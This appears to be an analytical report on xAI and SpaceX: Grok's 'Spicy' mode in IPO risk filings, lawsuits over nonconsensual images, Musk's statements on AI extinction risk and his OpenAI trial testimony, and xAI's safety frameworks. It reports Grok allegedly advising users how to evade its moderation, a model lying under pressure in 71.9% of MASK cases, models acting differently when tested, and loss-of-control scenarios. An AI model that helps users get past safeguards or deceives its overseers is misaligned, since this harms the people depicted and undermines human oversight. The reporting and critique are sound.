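SpaceX had to file an S-1, which discloses a company's material risks to the US securities regulator, before it could sell shares to the public. Reuters saw a version in April, and SpaceX publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 20 May. Investors can sue over a serious falsehood or omission in an S-1, so SpaceX had good reason to be more careful in it than Musk is on X.

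SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, discusses the risks of two Grok modes. "Spicy" is a mode of Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, that permits sexually suggestive content, and "Unhinged" is a voice mode. SpaceX wrote that because these modes may be "more irreverent and harsher" than its standard products, "they present heightened risks". It listed "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among those risks and added that offering the modes could bring more lawsuits and investigations.

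The filing differs most clearly from the posts on why such images get made. In March, Musk promoted the same generator with the line "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. SpaceX later told investors that the way it designed some of its features increased the risk of such images. In November, X's safety team blamed people who had set out to break its terms of service. Both explanations can be true, since a user can break the rules with a tool that makes it easy, but the safety team told the public only about the users.

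SpaceX also disclosed investigations in the US and abroad into allegations that people had used its AI products to create explicit images without consent or sexualized content depicting children. One was an Irish inquiry, opened in February, into whether Grok's handling of Europeans' personal data, including children's, had broken EU privacy law. SpaceX warned that regulators might force it to restrict or discontinue its "less constrained modes", and that Apple and Google could remove its apps from their stores, as US lawmakers had already asked them to do.

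SpaceX listed "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past" among the possible consequences of the investigations. The last clause may refer to the blocks on Grok in January or to Brazil's 2024 block of X, which was for unrelated reasons, because the passage covers inquiries into both Grok and X.

By listing these risks, SpaceX did not admit that it had been careless or had broken any law. It conceded only that some modes of its products carry more risk than others. It called the claims about images "allegations", referred to "misuse" of Grok, and said it would defend itself vigorously in court. US law requires companies to list what could go wrong, and a long list also protects them if investors later complain that nobody warned them. Listing an outcome doesn't mean the company expects it.

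Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, reported that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for lawsuits, partly because of complaints about sexualized images. The note to SpaceX's 2025 accounts gives the sum as $530 million, for losses across the whole company that were "probable and reasonably estimable" on 31 December 2025. The note does not divide the sum by case, and SpaceX says the image lawsuits did not begin until January 2026.

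Two older disputes in the same note could account for a good part of the $530 million. A jury verdict over video patents had cost Twitter $105 million plus $67 million in interest, and the European Commission had fined X and related parties €120 million over issues including its blue checkmarks. Accounting rules sometimes let a company include a claim that arrives after the year ends, so the total may also cover the image suits. But the note gives no basis for treating $530 million, or any particular share of it, as the expected cost of the scandal.

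By August the reserve had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists Grok's deepfakes among the disputes in that filing, alongside privacy and patent cases. A reserve can shrink because a company pays a claim or because it expects to lose less, so the fall alone doesn't show that the image cases were going well.

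### Lawsuits by states and by the company

In January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. They asked how it would make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images, remove the existing ones, and let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*. California sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, two days after X announced its limits.

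Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, on 23 November 2026, under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the company left out safeguards that most major AI developers use, and promoted "spicy mode" to win users for a lagging product. It also alleges that X's January statements about the new limits were "false, deceptive or misleading", because people could still make the images through the app and website. In his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones accuses the company of giving users "false reassurances". Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation.

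Some of these claims are easier to support than others. Virginia says Grok's published system prompt included the instruction to "assume good intent", which a court can check against the published text. The claim about the January statements will probably depend on whether an ordinary user would have understood that "the Grok account" did not include the app. Restricting image tools to subscribers did give people a reason to pay, but Virginia overstates its case in arguing that this "simply made that generation profitable", because Conger and colleagues found that the restriction significantly reduced the number of images.

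Both states' complaints draw heavily on news reports, and Virginia's also cites the Center's estimate, so they add little independent evidence about the scale of the problem. Virginia's own investigators, however, allege that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that Grok itself advised users on getting around it, according to Claims Journal. If a court accepts this, X will find it hard to maintain that offenders had to work "aggressively" to defeat its safeguards.

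In its 23 November post, the safety team blamed users and said that X had blocked requests for such material and worked with law enforcement to pursue the people responsible. SpaceX has also blamed users in court, suing at least two people in the US who it alleges misused Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Those allegations are also unproven, and a ruling against the users would not settle whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

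SpaceX also faces more than a dozen suits from individuals who say Grok generated sexual images of them. KQED reported that xAI asked the judge in a proposed class action in San José to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. In its defense against Jess Asato, the British lawmaker, the company argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach a person's right to privacy. This differs from the argument it makes on X, and would defeat her claim whether or not the users had broken its rules.

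## What Musk has said about AI and human extinction

For almost ten years before he founded xAI, Musk had been warning that AI might destroy humanity. He has since grown more cheerful about it, but has not said that the danger has shrunk.

### From the "demon" to xAI

In 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk suggested that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". He compared its developers to the man in a story who is sure he can control the demon he summons, which he said "doesn't work out". *Elon Musk Fears A.I* (Leaf, 2017) also quotes a milder remark from 2016, that "not all AI futures are benign". In 2018 Musk told the television program "Axios on HBO" that humans must merge with machines to overcome the threat, and complained that people worried more about name-calling than about "whether AI will destroy humanity" (Axios, *Elon Musk*).

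Much of Musk's worry was about Google. He used to stay at the home of Google cofounder Larry Page and debate AI with him late into the night. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page "was not taking A.I. safety seriously enough" and wanted a "digital God" as soon as possible, according to The Daily Upside. Musk said that Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about an AI that might be sentient, and that this led him to help start OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit counterweight to Google.

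In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to a Russian news report, АПН's *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026). Four months later he presented xAI in an audio event on Twitter and said it would compete with OpenAI to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity, according to Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*. Signing the letter and then founding xAI could be consistent, since he may have preferred a pause and settled for competing when none came. But anyone planning to enter the race late would also benefit if the leaders stopped.

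### The estimates

The figure most often attached to Musk is a 10% to 20% chance of disaster. These are the main occasions on which he gave a number, or someone pressed him for one, along with his latest statements:

- March 2024: on a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, agreeing with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He still thought abundance the more probable outcome. This comes from a third party's summary, *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)* (2024).
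- July 2026: Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded him of his 10% to 20% chance of "killer robots wiping out humanity". He answered, "It's not zero." When she asked again whether he still held to the figure, he talked about the heat death of the universe. A partial transcript appears as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).
- September 2026: Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI destroying humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).
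- October 2026: he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that there was some chance of AI threatening humanity's existence and that he could do nothing to stop it. Колиниченко (2026), in *Маск*, reported the remark in Russian.
- 1 December 2026: in an interview with Tablet magazine, he listed a superintelligence that kills all or nearly all people among the things that could end humanity's rise, next to a global nuclear war. He again said that the chance was not zero, according to 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026), a Chinese report.

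In the Economist interview, Minton Beddoes gave the 10% to 20% figure, and Musk neither repeated nor disputed it. Some accounts, including АПН's and the summary printed above the transcript, say that Musk repeated the figure himself, but Minton Beddoes is speaking at the point the summary cites.

There is no good evidence that Musk's estimate has changed. Cruz's account matches the 2024 figure, though it is second-hand and Cruz may have been recalling an older conversation. Musk's public wording has changed to "not zero", which is consistent with 20% but also with one in a million.

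Musk doesn't seem to have explained how he arrived at his estimate. His agreement with Hinton gives it some authority, but is not a calculation. He also hasn't specified a time period, and the outcome he describes varies from "catastrophe" to everyone dying, so nobody could check the estimate even in principle.

Musk's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have moved slightly later, but his range for the risk has stayed the same. In 2024 he gave even odds that AI would be better than any individual human by the end of 2025, and expected it to exceed all humans combined by 2029 or 2030. In the spring of 2026 he said AI was "getting close" to matching any human and might be smarter than any human in 2027. That July he guessed that AI would exceed all humans combined in about five years, around 2031. Two years of rapid progress and a later schedule would normally change a calculated risk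 at least slightly, so the fixed range looks more like a rough impression than the output of a model.

The larger change is in his attitude. In July 2025, the day after xAI released Grok 4, Hetzner reported that Musk would still want to be there to see it even if AI proved bad for humanity (*Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025). At the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, in September 2026, he answered a question about growing fears of AI by joking that we are all going to die anyway (TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*). He had told Minton Beddoes that he could see no way to stop AI's momentum and had decided to "look on the bright side".

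Interviews are decent evidence of this kind of attitude but weaker evidence of a probability, because Musk faces no penalty for being vague or wrong. He raised the alarm in 2014, when he had no AI company to promote, which counts in favor of his sincerity. Since 2023, by repeating his warnings, he has also been telling investors and customers how powerful his product might become.

### Why he builds what he fears

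Musk gave the fullest recent version of his reasoning to Isaacson, in a podcast released on 20 October 2026. An edited Chinese version, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), preserves the argument, though not his exact words:

1. AI development is a worldwide race that no individual can call off.
2. Someone who fears it can therefore watch or take part, and a participant may get the means to correct AI models from the inside.
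3. The most important correction is to train AI to seek the truth as far as possible and to be curious about the universe.
4. A curious superintelligence would value human civilization as something to study. It would treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them.

Musk supports the third step of his argument with the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to bring the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. It satisfies both by killing the crew and delivering the bodies. Musk concludes that training a model to accept contradictory claims as true could lead it to do something similar.

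The story does show how an order to deceive can conflict with other orders and end badly. Honesty would also help with supervision, since an honest AI would tell its developers what it was planning. But a system can have accurate beliefs about people, including that they want to live, and still not care what happens to them.

Curiosity might not stop a superintelligence from harming humanity either. Biologists kill specimens of animals that fascinate them. A superintelligence that wanted to study humanity might need only a few thousand people, and it might find another use for the planet more interesting. Musk's comparison with chimpanzees is not very comforting, because they are endangered even though humans find them fascinating. People harmed them mostly in pursuit of other things, such as land.

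In the Tablet interview, Musk suggested that developers could give AI the goal of maximizing the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, according to another edited version from 虎嗅网, also titled *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). This partly fills the gap because the goal concerns people and so requires more than truth-seeking. Developers would still have to define the goal and reliably train AI to pursue it, and xAI had trouble in 2025 keeping Grok politically neutral and preventing it from praising Hitler.

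The first two steps depend on how another competitor affects the race. Musk has added a competitor before. He told Minton Beddoes that founding OpenAI, from which Anthropic later split off, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration" and that he could be sad about it or "join the club".

If the AI race cannot be stopped, one more company may not speed it up much, and running one gives Musk some influence over it. In the same interview he proposed that rival labs review one another's most advanced models, which he could hardly offer without a lab of his own. However, his influence and the pressure xAI puts on rivals to move faster probably both grow as xAI gets closer to the leading labs. Joining the race makes extinction less likely only if xAI is careful enough to make up for that pressure.

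Musk has also been inconsistent about whether anyone should slow down. In July he said that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", because abundance was the most likely result. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. Musk posted, "Dario is right", but the post did not commit xAI to anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei too (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*; Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Musk's two statements don't strictly conflict, because one can favor slowing AI without wanting to stop it.

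### Under oath

In spring 2026, Musk had to answer follow-up questions in federal court in Oakland, California, about his statements on AI and human extinction. He had sued OpenAI, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in late April, and Musk was the first witness.

Before the jurors came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. She also noted that Musk was building a competing AI company despite those risks. Musk still testified that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI.

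Musk's main safety claim was that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He said those building artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks, should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he was able to avoid elaborating because xAI's owner, SpaceX, was in a quiet period before a share sale, when securities rules restrict what a company may say in public.

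When William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety protocols, Musk replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe. By this reasoning xAI cannot be safe either. Musk could have made a weaker claim, for instance that the need for profit tempts a company to hurry but good management can resist the temptation. But OpenAI could have used that claim to defend itself too.

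Savitt then asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes the same kind of document under the name "model card", so he may have been joking or quibbling over the term. His reply is weak evidence that he had never heard of such documents. His answer about the protocols is more telling, because he judged OpenAI's safety from its business model without naming anything the company did or failed to do.

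OpenAI did not dispute that AI could be dangerous. Savitt suggested that Musk's worry seemed to grow whenever someone else was in charge, and that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it. Brockman testified that Musk had said "people needed to know he was in charge". Altman told the jury in May that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). Savitt also questioned Musk's account of meeting President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, asking whether anyone else had said the meeting was about AI safety.

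Musk replied that he could have made OpenAI a for-profit company from the start, like his others. "I deliberately chose this," he said, "for the public good."

OpenAI's case casts more doubt on Musk's claim that profit rules out safety than on the sincerity of his fear of AI. He had voiced that fear before OpenAI existed, and someone truly afraid of AI might well want to control it. But if he sought a controlling stake in OpenAI, or a merger with Tesla, a publicly traded company, he cannot have believed at the time that profit ruled out safety. Altman and Brockman were defendants, so their recollections need the same caution as his.

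Musk's oath matters most for questions of fact, such as what the founders agreed in 2015 or whether xAI seeks a profit. It adds little to his predictions, since it would be very hard to show that he lied about what he expects AI to do. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, so a verdict for either side would not have settled the question of extinction. Musk had also asked for Altman's removal from OpenAI's board, and Altman was still running the company in September.

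### xAI's safety documents

xAI's policies are much more reserved than its founder's statements. The draft that xAI (2025) published in February 2025 applied only to models not yet in development. The company promised an updated version within three months, but xAI (2025) dated the next version 20 August, about three months late. It published its first model card around the same time, about six weeks after releasing Grok 4.

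The version that xAI (2025) updated on 30 December 2025 set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The one for weapons required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry. The only one for loss of control required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask the model a neutral question to find out what it holds to be true, ask again in a setting that pushes it to say something else, and compare the answers. A model would pass if it lied in fewer than half of these cases. A pass would not show whether the model had goals of its own, whether it would resist being shut down, or whether it could do serious harm if it did. xAI acknowledged in the same document that a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

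AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI that pursues disastrous goals against its makers' wishes. xAI had not replied to the criticism. The best defense of the test is Musk's theory that an AI which does not lie is the safest kind. But under that theory a limit of one in two is very lax, and if the theory is wrong, the test has little bearing on extinction.

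xAI exceeded even this limit almost immediately. A week after the August framework came out, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, whose model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. A longer version of the criticism, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the company's reasons. The model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Both points are reasonable, but the limit had no exception for them, and xAI didn't directly acknowledge having broken it. It does deserve some credit for printing the figure that made this visible.

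The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 is fuller in other ways. It covers four kinds of risk, requires a full assessment at least once a year, and defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. xAI says that it trains models against deception, tests AI agents in closed environments, and will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the framework has no numerical limits and refers to thresholds and risk tiers without giving them, so outsiders could no longer catch a breach like the one in 2025. Because the MASK limit was so weak, losing it did less harm to safety than to accountability.

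xAI calls the exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" and says their probabilities are hard to predict. This is more careful than giving an unexplained 10% to 20%. Three weeks after the framework took effect, though, Musk told Minton Beddoes that humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. Companies write such policies partly for regulators in California and the European Union, so the framework is better evidence of what xAI is willing to be held to than of what anyone there believes.

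In July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute campaigns on AI risk and published the 2023 letter that Musk signed, so it isn't hostile to his stated fears. The grades partly measure how much companies disclose, and xAI may do safety work that it doesn't publish. They don't estimate how likely Grok is to kill anyone. Anthropic, also a for-profit company, came first, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony that profit and safety cannot go together. The ranking also weakens his case for joining the AI race, which depends on xAI being more careful than its rivals.
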